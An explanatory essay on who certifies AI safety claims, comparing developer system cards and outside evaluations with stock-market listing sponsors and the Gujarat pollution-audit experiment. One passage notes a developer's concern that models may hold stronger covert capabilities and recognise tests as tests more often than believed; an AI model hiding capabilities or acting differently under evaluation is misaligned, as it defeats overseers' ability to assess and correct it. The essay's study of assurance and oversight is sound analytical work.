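# Sponsor-certified disclosures and third-party attestation of AI safety claims

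## Who certifies a safety claim, and what a certificate says

AI developers publish documents describing how dangerous their models are and how well the company controls those dangers. The developer normally writes the document, decides which outsiders may check it, and gains if customers, investors and officials believe it. Financial markets and environmental regulators have worked with similar arrangements for much longer and use two methods to make such documents more credible. In sponsor certification, a party with a stake in the disclosure signs a statement that it is accurate and complete. In third-party attestation, an outside body that neither made the product nor has a user's interest in it reviews the claim, then formally states that it is true or that the product meets stated requirements.

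One example is a claim that Anthropic made on 1 September 2026 about Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it developed and allows only vetted people and organisations to use directly. In the *System Card* (2026), the report that accompanies the model, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of a higher threshold, CB-2, at which a model would functionally replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of novel weapons.

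Anthropic made the claim about its own product, against a threshold that it also wrote and had recently changed. Its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has a section on an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reason to revise a threshold as its models change, but readers then need to know which version a claim refers to. In the card's summary, Anthropic cites outside testing for a separate judgement, on automated AI research, but none for the judgement on weapons. If the weapons judgement is wrong, the worst harm would fall on the victims of a novel weapon, who had no part in that judgement.

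Claims of this kind also build on one another. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, Anthropic placed the new model below CB-2 as well. Its main reasons were that the results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1 and that several weaknesses it had considered disqualifying remained. The inference is sensible enough, but any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over to the later one.

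### The parties and what they sign

The *issuer* is the organisation whose product, securities or conduct a disclosure describes. For AI safety claims, the issuer is the developer. A *sponsor* is any party that vouches for the disclosure and gains if others believe it. The sponsor is often the issuer itself, but on some stock markets it is a separate firm, called a "listing sponsor", that the issuer pays to vouch for it. The *relying party* acts on the disclosure without being able to check it. It might be a hospital that buys access to the model, an insurer that prices a policy, or a resident who takes no precautions because the risk sounds low.

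The issuer's written claim is the *assertion*. An *attestation* is a formal statement about a claim or a product, made after a review. The usual reference for these terms is ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international vocabulary. Under its definition, an attestation rests on a decision that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met, so an auditor needs those requirements before the audit starts. Nobody can attest in this sense that a model is "safe" until somebody has written down what safe requires. The *scope* of an attestation is the range of things and characteristics it covers.

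ISO/IEC sorts checking by the relation between the checker and the thing checked.

| | Who does the checking | Examples | Name of the resulting statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First party | The organisation that provides the thing, or is the thing | Designers, owners, investors, promoters | Declaration |
| Second party | Someone with a user's interest in it | Purchasers, consumer groups, regulators acting for the public | No special term |
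| Third party | A body independent of the provider, with no user's interest | An independent certification body | Certification (accreditation, if the thing checked is itself a checking body) |

Under ISO/IEC's definitions, a consultant who works on the issuer's behalf and under its control counts as first party, even if the report carries the consultant's own name. A developer's own model would also count as first party. Anthropic's August report, for example, contains a section in which Claude reviews the company's risk assessment, which in ISO/IEC's terms is the provider checking itself. A regulator that tests products to protect the public counts as second party, as buyers do.

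The definition of a third party does not refer to money. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and separately defines impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. A firm that the issuer selects and pays can therefore be a third party and still have a reason to please its client, a problem auditors call "auditee pays".

"Certification" also means different things in different fields. ISO/IEC reserves the term for third parties, so a sponsor's signed statement would be a declaration. In finance, company officers and paid advisers can also "certify" something, and "sponsor certification" follows that broader usage. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "certified" alone whether an outsider was involved in an AI document's claims.

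ISO/IEC distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A checker can verify a claim that Mythos 5.1 obtained a certain score on a certain test. But the claim that the model could not stand in for a scarce weapons expert concerns what people might do with it later, so a checker can only judge whether it is plausible. Developers often put both kinds of claim in the same paragraph.

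### Reasonable and limited assurance

Two attesters may sign off on the same assertion after doing very different amounts of work. The *level of assurance* is how much confidence the conclusion is meant to give. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) set out two levels in *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), a standard that accountants apply to matters outside the financial accounts. Both levels depend on engagement risk, the chance that the attester gives a wrong conclusion when the information contains a material misstatement.

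For *reasonable assurance*, the attester reduces the risk of missing a material misstatement to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion, roughly "in our opinion the developer's statement is correct, measured against its criteria". For *limited assurance*, the attester does less work, accepts a higher remaining risk, and reports only whether anything came to its attention that suggests a material misstatement. "Nothing came to our attention" can sound as strong as a positive opinion, but the assurance it gives depends on how thoroughly the attester looked.

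Reasonable and limited assurance differ in the kind of work they require as well as the amount. For reasonable assurance, the attester has to understand the issuer's internal controls over preparing the information, judge their design, and do more than ask staff to confirm that the controls exist in practice. For limited assurance, the attester only needs to consider how the issuer prepared the information, identify where misstatements are likely, and focus its work there. If it finds something suspicious, however, it must investigate until it can decide whether the matter amounts to a misstatement.

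At either level, the IAASB requires criteria to be suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and to be available to the intended users. "Functionally replacing rare expert talent" would probably not pass as it stands, because two competent reviewers could read the same test records and disagree about whether the model had done it. An accountant would have to get the criterion made more precise or decline to treat the work as an assurance engagement.

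Neither level is a guarantee. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public takes an audit to mean that there is no fraud, while auditors see their task as more modest. The paper proposes a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, partly so that readers can see which assumptions an audit left untested.

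### From the laboratory to the reader

The issuer of a safety claim gathers facts and drafts a document, someone certifies the document, and someone else acts on it. A false or partial statement can enter at each step, and in most cases this can happen without anyone lying.

While gathering facts, the issuer chooses which models to test, in which configuration, and how thoroughly. A test that gives the model too little time or computing power will understate what it can do. Brundage and colleagues describe a failure they call portfolio blindness, in which an auditor correctly finds that the flagship product is well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere in the company, so the finding gives a misleading picture of the company as a whole. This can happen because developers keep many versions of a model at once, including research models, variants for particular customers, and internal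 tools with wider permissions than the public product.

At the drafting stage, the issuer decides which results to report and how to word them. The phrase "we found no evidence of" can follow a long search or a short one. Brundage and colleagues note that readers of public documents can rarely tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. The IAASB counts omissions as misstatements, intentional or not, so a document can be misstated even if every sentence in it is accurate.

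A sponsor may certify a safety claim on the word of staff who are working to a launch date, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. An outside attester may instead be constrained by the terms of its contract. Under the IAASB's rules, an accountant must normally refuse an assurance engagement if the client's limits on the work would leave no basis for a conclusion. The accountant also may not change the terms midway without reasonable justification, and must still consider evidence collected before any change. These rules bind practitioners who claim to follow the standard. AI evaluators mostly work under one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and developers have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results.

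The outside testing of Opus 5.5 is an unusually well-documented example of a narrow evaluation. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked under an unpaid agreement. It had access to the model through Anthropic's programming interface for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR addressed two questions, both about whether AI was dramatically accelerating AI research at Anthropic. It said that it did not intend to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the aims its developers intend.

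METR was therefore collecting its own evidence on a question it had framed itself. It gave no opinion on Anthropic's assertion about CB-2 or any other threshold, so its work was not an attestation. It was still useful, and METR was candid about the work's limits.

Those limits can be lost by the time the claim reaches a relying party. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's launch page for customers, states that external evaluators, including METR, tested the model before release. The next sentence states that Opus 5.5 is the strongest performer to date on Anthropic's own alignment audit. Even if both statements are true, a hurried buyer could conclude that METR had vouched for the model's alignment, which METR had expressly declined to assess.

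A safety claim can also become outdated, because developers keep changing the software around a model, including its filters and the tools it can use. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. ISO/IEC's vocabulary provides for this with surveillance, meaning repeated checks that keep a statement valid, and with suspension and withdrawal of the statement. A system card has an issue date but usually no provision for surveillance, suspension or withdrawal.

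### The conflict of interest

The sponsor of a safety claim knows the most about whether it is true and gains the most if people believe it. For a developer about to release a model, an unfavourable finding can mean delay, expensive safeguards or lost sales, and the people who would report the finding work for that developer. An outsider has less reason to distort the finding but usually sees far less of the evidence.

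A conflict of interest arises from a person's position, and it exists even when everything that person writes is accurate. In its September card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents. This shows that an interested party can publish unwelcome news about itself, but readers cannot tell from a candid passage whether the rest of the document is equally candid.

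Incompetence is a separate problem, since a developer with no commercial stake might still lack the biologists to design a good test. Honest error is another, since capable people can measure carefully and still get the wrong answer. In its August report, Anthropic lists limitations of its own case, including that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests as tests more often, than it believes. An outside reviewer who used the same methods could make the same mistakes.

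Better-qualified testers help with incompetence, and a second team using other methods helps with error. A conflict of interest requires a checker with no stake in the answer, or a penalty large enough to change the sponsor's incentives. Deliberate deception is even harder to address. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at the lower two of their four levels to catch some mistakes but to be less likely to catch fraud. In January 2026, they judged that the upper two levels were not yet feasible.

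### Why publication alone does not settle it

Publishing everything would help readers judge safety claims for themselves, but as an alternative to certification it faces two obstacles in AI, which Brundage and colleagues describe. Much of the evidence is legitimately confidential, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. OpenAI, summarising a report on verifiable claims that its staff wrote with outside co-authors, acknowledged that people outside a company can find it hard to check whether its systems are consistent with its principles. The report's ten mechanisms include third-party auditing.

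Both problems apply to the CB-2 claim. Detailed records of how testers tried to extract weapons advice from a model could help someone build a weapon, and developers already withhold parts of their chemical and biological threat models for that reason. Even if they had the records, most readers could not tell a dangerous answer from a confident but useless one. Developers may also keep some of the most capable systems for internal use only.

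Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that assess AI systems, so they have some stake in the demand for audits. They also concede that companies could and should publish more. But confidentiality is sometimes justified and sometimes merely convenient, and readers cannot tell which without seeing the withheld material.

### Five questions for any disclosure

The same five questions apply to a stock-market prospectus, a pollution report and a system card.

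1. *Who writes it?* The writer selects the facts, and often the yardstick as well. If an outsider wrote the text, it matters whether the issuer could edit it.
2. *Who signs it?* A named officer, a paid adviser and an independent body each put something different at stake, and an unsigned corporate document may put no individual at risk.
3. *Who chooses and pays the checker?* An unpaid evaluator may still depend on the issuer for access to the next model.
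4. *What is in scope?* This covers the claims, systems, period and criteria, along with the level of assurance.
5. *What follows if the statement is false?* ISO/IEC notes that an attestation does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee. The consequence has to come from somewhere else, such as a statute, a contract, a regulator able to bar the signer from further work, or customers who leave. Where none of these applies, a false statement costs the signer very little.

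## Stock-market sponsors who vouch for a company's information document

A company normally has to publish a prospectus approved by a securities regulator before it offers shares widely to the European public. Exchanges also run markets with lighter rules for smaller companies, which can often join without a prospectus. The company instead writes a shorter document, and a private firm that it selects and pays vouches for the company to the exchange. Euronext, which runs exchanges in several European countries, calls this firm a Listing Sponsor. London's AIM market calls it a nominated adviser. Hong Kong also has sponsors, but they work on full prospectuses and hold licences from the securities regulator.

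Euronext Growth is Euronext's market for smaller companies. Euronext (2026) reported in June that the market had more than 550 companies, together worth around €40 billion. Retail investors, meaning individuals investing their own money, accounted for close to a third of the trading in 2025. They can rarely check a company's claims for themselves.

### What the company declares

Under Euronext's (2024) rule book, which took effect on 2 May 2024, a company joining Euronext Growth must publish an Information Document if the law does not require a prospectus or a national equivalent. This typically happens after a private placement, where the company sells shares only to professional investors, or to fewer than 150 other people in each country. The company must make at least €2.5 million of shares available and have two years of audited accounts, unless Euronext exempts it from the accounts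 requirement. Once trading starts, people who took no part in the placement can also buy the shares.

Euronext's *Notice Information Document* (2025) sets out what a company's information document must contain for the markets in Brussels, Dublin, Lisbon and Paris. The company must describe its business, its strategy and the risks specific to it, with the most serious risks first. It must name its managers and main shareholders, and disclose any bankruptcy or fraud conviction involving its managers or directors over at least the previous five years. It must also disclose lawsuits, important contracts and deals with insiders. A company with no record of earnings must explain whether it can pay for twelve months of planned business and when it expects to make a profit.

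The people responsible for the document identify themselves in it and declare that, to the best of their knowledge, the information is fair and accurate and leaves out nothing material. If they find a material error before trading begins, the company must publish a correction. Their declaration covers the whole document but is limited to what they know, so a director who never asked about a doubtful contract could sign it honestly.

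A standard statement on the first page divides responsibility for the document. The issuer has drawn it up, the Listing Sponsor has reviewed it, and Euronext has reviewed its "completeness, consistency and comprehensibility". A document could meet all three of Euronext's criteria and still describe a factory that does not exist. Unless it has agreed otherwise, Euronext limits its liability to fraud, gross negligence and wilful misconduct established by a court.

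### What the Listing Sponsor declares

A firm needs accreditation from Euronext to act as a Listing Sponsor. To qualify, it normally needs two years' experience advising companies, at least two share transactions in the previous two years, and two or more qualified permanent staff. Sponsors other than banks and investment firms must carry professional indemnity insurance. Euronext also considers how much new business an applicant is likely to bring to the market, so it has a commercial reason to want more of the sponsors it polices.

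The sponsor then signs a certificate for each company it brings to the market. In Euronext's *Declaration by Listing Sponsor in connection with a first Admission to trading* (2024), a template for that certificate, the sponsor confirms that:

- it has explained the legal requirements to the company;
- the company meets the conditions for admission;
- a prospectus or Information Document is publicly available;
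- it has carried out due diligence, meaning an investigation of the company, "in accordance with generally accepted procedures";
- in its opinion, after careful enquiry, the company has enough working capital for at least twelve months (sponsors in Dublin do not give this opinion);
- the company has taken steps to meet its future reporting duties.

On this form, the sponsor states that it investigated the company and that an Information Document exists, but it doesn't certify that the document is accurate. Under the rule book, the sponsor must also have reviewed the document, and a separate clause requires it to satisfy itself that "all information provided" is correct, complete and not misleading. That clause is one of the sponsor's duties towards Euronext, however, and the public sees only the first-page statement that the sponsor has reviewed the document. An investor could easily mistake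 that statement for an opinion that the contents are true.

The phrase "generally accepted procedures" also doesn't specify how much work the sponsor must do. Euronext attaches a long checklist to the form, covering loans, lawsuits, leases, patents and tax, but offers it for guidance only. Much of the checklist is documents to collect from the company and questions for its managers, who have to describe, for example, what their ten largest customers contribute to sales. A sponsor who only writes down the managers' answers will repeat any lies they tell.

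Companies already listed elsewhere can join by a simpler route, in which the sponsor certifies that the company has met the other market's disclosure rules. Euronext asks the operator of that market to confirm this. If the operator does not reply within ten business days, Euronext treats the certificate as valid.

Sponsors must tell Euronext about possible conflicts of interest. Owning shares in the company counts as a conflict, unless the sponsor is under official supervision and keeps the relevant staff apart. Euronext does not treat the ordinary fee from the company as a conflict. The company must also disclose any stake the sponsor holds. Sponsors that are not banks or investment firms cannot take shares in the company as payment, and they must wait three months between signing the contract and the first day of trading.

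If a sponsor breaks the rules, Euronext can issue a notice, bar it from bringing new companies to the market, or end its accreditation. A barred sponsor still has to look after the companies it has already brought in. The rules bind only Euronext, the sponsors, the issuers and the trading firms, so an investor who wants compensation has to find grounds for a claim in national law.

### London and Hong Kong

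The London Stock Exchange opened AIM in 1995, and every company on it must keep a nominated adviser, or "Nomad". The Nomad declares to the exchange that, to the best of its knowledge and after due and careful enquiry, both the company is appropriate for AIM and its admission document contains what the rules require. The Nomad also has some power over its client, because if it resigns, the exchange suspends trading in the shares, and the company loses its place on AIM unless it finds a replacement within a month.

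The exchange can censure, fine or remove a Nomad. In 2007 it fined the Nomad Nabarro Wells £250,000 and publicly censured it for weak checks on companies the firm had brought to AIM. A Nomad owes its duties under the AIM rules only to the exchange, so a shareholder who loses money cannot sue it for breaching those duties.

In Hong Kong, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) licenses sponsors and sets out how they must investigate a company. Paragraph 17 of its code of conduct, which took effect in October 2013, requires a sponsor to finish all reasonable due diligence before it files the listing application, except on matters that can only be settled later. The sponsor must approach the company's statements with professional scepticism and cannot simply accept an expert's report. When it interviews major customers and suppliers, it should choose whom to speak to and confirm that they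 are who they claim to be.

Hong Kong sponsors also declare more than their European counterparts. Under the exchange's listing rules, a sponsor states that it has made reasonable enquiries and has reasonable grounds to believe that the information in the document, apart from the sections written by experts, is true and omits nothing material. Of the three markets, Hong Kong comes closest to requiring a sponsor's opinion on the document itself.

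| | Euronext Growth (Brussels, Dublin, Lisbon, Paris) | AIM | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the sponsor | The company | The company | The company |
| What the sponsor declares | It has investigated the company, which meets the conditions for admission | The company is suitable and the document has the required contents | It has reasonable grounds to believe the document is true and complete |
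| Who can discipline the sponsor | Euronext: notice, ban on new admissions, loss of accreditation | London Stock Exchange: censure, fine, removal | SFC: reprimand, fine, suspension or loss of licence |
| Whom investors can sue | Depends on national law | Mainly the company and its directors | Directors and anyone who authorised the prospectus |

Hong Kong's law on false prospectuses does not explicitly mention sponsors, and in 2012 the SFC proposed changing it to make clear that they are liable. The SFC can also ask a court to order compensation for investors. In the United States, statute explicitly lets buyers in a registered offering sue its underwriters.

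### China Forestry and the penalties of 2019

China Forestry managed plantations in mainland China and sold the timber. It listed in Hong Kong in December 2009, raising a little over US$200 million, with UBS and Standard Chartered as joint sponsors. Trading in its shares stopped in January 2011 after the auditor reported irregularities in the company's books. The company eventually went into liquidation.

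Paragraph 17 did not yet exist in 2009, but sponsors already had to make reasonable enquiries and give the exchange a declaration about the results. The two banks had therefore told the exchange that they had reasonable grounds to believe what China Forestry said about itself. The SFC found that the banks had not properly verified that the forests existed, that the company held the rights to them, or that its customers were genuine.

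These are the most basic questions an investor could ask about a timber company. Answering them requires no rare expertise, but it takes time, travel and a willingness to doubt a client who is paying for the work and wants to list soon. The banks had plenty of documents from the company, but no one can establish an issuer's honesty from documents the issuer supplied.

The SFC announced its penalties on 14 March 2019, together with penalties over another company, Tianhe Chemicals, which had listed in 2014. Among other failings in the Tianhe case, it criticised the sponsors' interviews with the company's customers. The fines were:

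- UBS, HK$375 million, for China Forestry, Tianhe and a third listing application;
- Morgan Stanley, HK$224 million, for Tianhe;
- Merrill Lynch, HK$128 million, for Tianhe;
- Standard Chartered, HK$59.7 million, for China Forestry.

The total came to HK$786.7 million, or about US$100 million. The SFC also barred UBS's Hong Kong securities business from acting as a sponsor for a year, and suspended for two years the licence of the UBS banker who had supervised the China Forestry work.

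These penalties were large and applied to an individual as well as his employer, but they came more than nine years after China Forestry listed. Bankers who earn a bonus in the year of a listing may well have left the firm by then, which weakens the deterrent. The fines did not compensate the people who had bought the shares, because such fines go to the government.

The SFC can impose harsher penalties than this. In 2012 it revoked the licence of Mega Capital (Asia) and fined it HK$42 million over its work as sponsor for Hontex, a textile company whose prospectus contained false figures. A small firm that depends on sponsor work goes out of business when it loses its licence, whereas a global bank banned for a year loses fees and suffers some embarrassment.

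### Do companies vetted by sponsors do worse?

The China Forestry case shows that paid sponsors can fail badly, but regulators approve bad prospectuses too. Comparing companies that enter the market through a sponsor with those that enter through a traditional regulator is more useful than looking at a single case.

Gerakos, Lang and Maffett (2013), in *Post-listing performance and private sector regulation*, compared how companies performed after listing on AIM and on traditionally regulated exchanges. The AIM companies returned less to investors and were more likely to fail.

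Part of that gap may come from the kind of company that chooses AIM. Young businesses with unproven products fail more often wherever they list, so a market built for them will have more failures even if every Nomad does its job. Researchers can adjust for measurable differences such as size and industry, but not for everything founders know about their company's prospects. But risk alone is a weaker explanation for the low returns, because investors who understood how risky these companies were should have paid less for the shares at the start. Persistently poor returns suggest that many buyers paid too much, as one would expect if the vetting gave them too much confidence.

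*Europe's Second Markets for Small Companies* (Vismara, Paleari and Ritter, 2012) found a similar pattern more widely, with companies on these junior markets giving worse long-run returns than those on the main markets. The comparison has the same difficulty, since the junior markets attract weaker companies and also vet them more lightly.

Which sponsor a company has also seems to matter. In *IPO survival in a reputational market*, Espenlaub, Khurshed and Mohamed (2012) found that companies brought to AIM by reputable Nomads survived about two years longer than those brought by other Nomads, and that AIM companies survived at rates broadly comparable to those of newly listed companies in North America. Gerakos and his co-authors report higher failure rates for AIM companies, so the result evidently depends on which companies are compared. Survival is also a weak measure of success, because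 a company can stay listed for years while its shareholders lose most of their money.

Reputable Nomads may improve their clients, or they may simply turn weak ones away. Either would give an investor reason to trust a Nomad's name, but the difference matters a good deal to someone designing a system of vouching, because weak companies that a careful Nomad rejects can go to a less careful one.

### The case for paying a private sponsor

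The main argument for these markets is that a company raising €2.5 million cannot afford to spend what a large company spends on a prospectus. If regulators required one, many sound small businesses would be kept off the market, and investors would either lose the chance to fund them or buy into them privately with even less information.

A sponsor can also get to know a company better than an official who reads its file. Euronext's rules give it up to thirty trading days to decide on a complete share application, while a sponsor may spend months with the company's managers and must stay in touch after the listing. The sponsor must notify Euronext if it learns that the company has broken the rules. A regulator with hundreds of companies to watch would struggle to stay in such close contact with each one.

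Reputation is supposed to keep the sponsor honest. A firm that brings companies to market year after year needs investors to keep buying, and each failure makes the next sale harder. The findings on Nomads give this some support. But the sponsor also has to please the companies that choose and pay it, and a company with something to hide will prefer a sponsor known for asking few questions. Reputation also works slowly, because the sponsor collects its fee at the listing and any damage to its name may not show for years.

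On balance, the defence is strongest where investors are professionals who know the sponsors and can afford to lose a stake in one small company. It is weaker where retail investors make up a large share of buyers, and Euronext wants more retail investors.

### Shorter documents and busier sponsors

In June 2026, Euronext launched IPOgo, a simpler way for companies raising up to €12 million to list on Euronext Growth. In France, a company that uses it can sell its entire initial offering to retail investors. Euronext (2026) promises in its brochure that documents will be about half as long and that the process can take as little as four months instead of six. Its head of primary markets, Mathieu Caron, called it "twice as fast", which overstates the reduction from six months to four.

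The shorter document follows the Listing Act, a European Union law that simplified prospectuses. Oslo Børs, Euronext's Norwegian exchange, explained the planned cuts in Euronext's *New content requirements and checklist for Information Documents* (2026). The proposal would replace several overlapping sets of requirements, including Oslo's own, with a single set for six countries. Unlike the Oslo rules, it had no separate sections on deals with insiders, lawsuits, material contracts or companies without proven earnings. Euronext lists the new requirements as effective from 2 November 2026.

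Companies would still have to disclose anything significant that an investor needs to know, and the proposal listed some of the deleted items as examples of what might be significant. It also added a few duties, such as explaining how the company will use the money it raises. But the company and its sponsor would now have to decide whether a deleted item is significant enough to include. Under a fixed heading for lawsuits, a company facing a serious case has to write something or leave a visible gap. Without that heading, if the document doesn't mention a lawsuit, a reader cannot tell whether there is none or the company and its sponsor decided it didn't matter.

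Shortening these documents has some merit, because few people read a long one to the end and companies often pad their list of risks to protect themselves from claims. But Euronext is reducing what companies must spell out while inviting in more of the investors least able to find it out for themselves. It also plans to use AI tools to support its document reviews (Euronext, 2026). These could help find gaps and contradictions, but they would not show whether a consistent story is true.

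Since 19 January 2026, a company joining Britain's AIM market has generally had to publish a document that the law treats as a type of prospectus. The exchange still sets most of the document's contents, and the financial regulator does not approve it, but investors now have a statutory claim against those responsible if it is false. This adds a financial consequence for the company and its directors, but the Nomad's duties to the exchange are largely unchanged.

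In Hong Kong, a surge of new listings has strained sponsors. In January 2026 the SFC complained to them about poorly prepared listing documents and about senior staff supervising too many applications at once. By then, Paragraph 17 had been in force for more than twelve years, and the penalties over China Forestry were nearly seven years old. The detailed code and heavy fines evidently did not stop standards from slipping once there was more work than experienced staff could handle.

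### What carries over to AI

A developer's system card has the same basic weakness as an Information Document, because the company being described controls most of the evidence. The sponsors of China Forestry needed to inspect the forests and speak to the customers independently. Similarly, an outside evaluator of an AI model needs to know that it is testing the version the company will release and that the records it receives are complete.

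The wording of the sponsor's certificate matters for AI too, because a firm could truthfully declare that it had done due diligence on a developer's safety claims without giving an opinion on whether they were correct. Anyone certifying a system card would therefore have to name the claim they support, such as Anthropic's CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1, and say what they did to check it.

The threat of losing a licence transfers less easily to AI. Euronext can end a sponsor's accreditation and the SFC can bar a firm from sponsor work, so a sponsor has something to lose by helping a dishonest client. A developer that vouches for its own system card holds no such licence. Outside evaluators can lose their reputation, but they also need continued access to models, which gives them a reason to be lenient. A licence would help only if the authority issuing it had the staff to spot poor work and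 was willing to remove a prominent firm.

The harm also falls on different people. Someone who buys shares in a small company chooses to take a risk. They can spread their money across many companies or refuse to buy at the offered price, and in most cases they can lose no more than they paid. If a court later finds that the document was false, compensation is a reasonable remedy because the loss was financial. Victims of an AI-assisted weapon would not have chosen the risk, and compensation could not undo the worst of the damage.

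Investors also find out fairly quickly when a sponsor was wrong. China Forestry's problems came to light within about fourteen months, and investors could then reassess its sponsors. A mistaken claim that a model cannot replace weapons experts might go unnoticed for years because nobody has tried to use the model that way. Meanwhile, the people who vouched for the claim would keep a good reputation they had not earned.

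## The Gujarat audit experiment and the problem of auditors paid by the audited

Studies of stock-market sponsors cannot easily separate the effect of weak vetting from the kind of company that chooses a lightly regulated market. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that avoided this problem by randomly selecting which factories would keep choosing their own pollution auditors. The researchers then compared the auditors' reports with measurements that a second team took at the same factories. Few other studies test so directly what happens when an organisation chooses and pays its own reviewer.

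### An audit scheme that nobody trusted

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, which thought inspections were failing, introduced India's first third-party environmental audits. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire an audit firm every year. The firm's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent its report to the plant and the Board.

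The court had foreseen some of the dangers, so a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the Board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and people at the plants all told the researchers that the scheme produced unreliable information. Plants that still hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly US$480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

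### Four changes at once

The study covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to submit these audits. The 240 plants in the control group kept the old arrangement. For the other 233, the treatment group, the researchers and the Board changed the terms for the 2009 and 2010 audits:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
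- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some control plants, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the Board. This let the researchers see how auditors behaved when they did not expect to be checked.

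### What the auditors reported

One of the pollutants was particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets from a boiler's chimney. Auditors reported that 93% of control plants met the legal limit for particulate matter, but 59% of the back-check readings at those plants were above it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, where a plant passes without standing out. 73% of them were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

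In the control group, 55.7% of back-check readings across all eight air and water pollutants were within the limits. Auditors reported a share 28.8 percentage points higher, and Duflo and colleagues treat this gap as the rate of false compliance reports. The gap was 23.4 points smaller in the treatment group, or about 5.4 points.

| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as compliant, all pollutants | 28.8% | About 5.4% |
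| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new terms therefore cut false reports by about 80%. About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a typical year, which could have distorted the comparison. When the researchers reweighted the results to account for the missing plants, the reduction was 19 percentage points instead of 23.

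In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for plants in both groups. Comparing each firm with itself, the researchers found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treatment plants than at control plants. Better auditors volunteering for the new scheme therefore does not explain the result. Much of the misreporting in Gujarat seems to have been a choice, since the same firms reported differently when the terms changed. Some scholars, by contrast, have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

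### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions again. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary) lower at plants in the treatment group than at those in the control group. Most of the difference was in water pollution. Neither the small estimated effect on air pollution nor the 2.7 percentage point rise in the share of readings within the limits was statistically distinguishable from zero.

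Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When the Board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the Board's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, the figure was below 10%.

The size of the effect also depends on a few very dirty control plants. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network to which all four economists belong, reports a 28% reduction for air and water pollutants. That figure is easier to understand, but it doesn't show that the evidence on air pollution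 was weak.

### Which change did the work?

The experiment tested the four changes as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. The main results therefore don't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone.

Pollution readings in the treatment group's audits jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when accuracy pay began, while the control group's stayed roughly flat. This suggests that the bonus mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks helped. At control plants, audit firms reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a back-check, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

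There are also good reasons to think the changes depended on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. And without an adequate fee, even an honest auditor might not be able to afford the measurements. The 80% reduction is therefore not evidence for a reform that copies only one of the four changes.

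Gujarat's regulator adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the Board approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Since March 2015, software has assigned the auditors so that neither officials nor audit firms can influence the choice.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also adopted random assignment of auditors nationally in its Environment Audit Rules. But the rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, and one clause still refers to audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company under review. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary from Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

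### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Gujarat. An auditor finds that a plant breaks the rules. Reporting this carries a 60% chance of losing a client worth 100,000, an expected cost of 60,000. If the auditor files a false report instead, there is a 5% chance that the regulator will catch it and impose a penalty of 400,000, an expected cost of 20,000. Lying therefore has the lower expected cost, and an auditor who cares only about money will do it.

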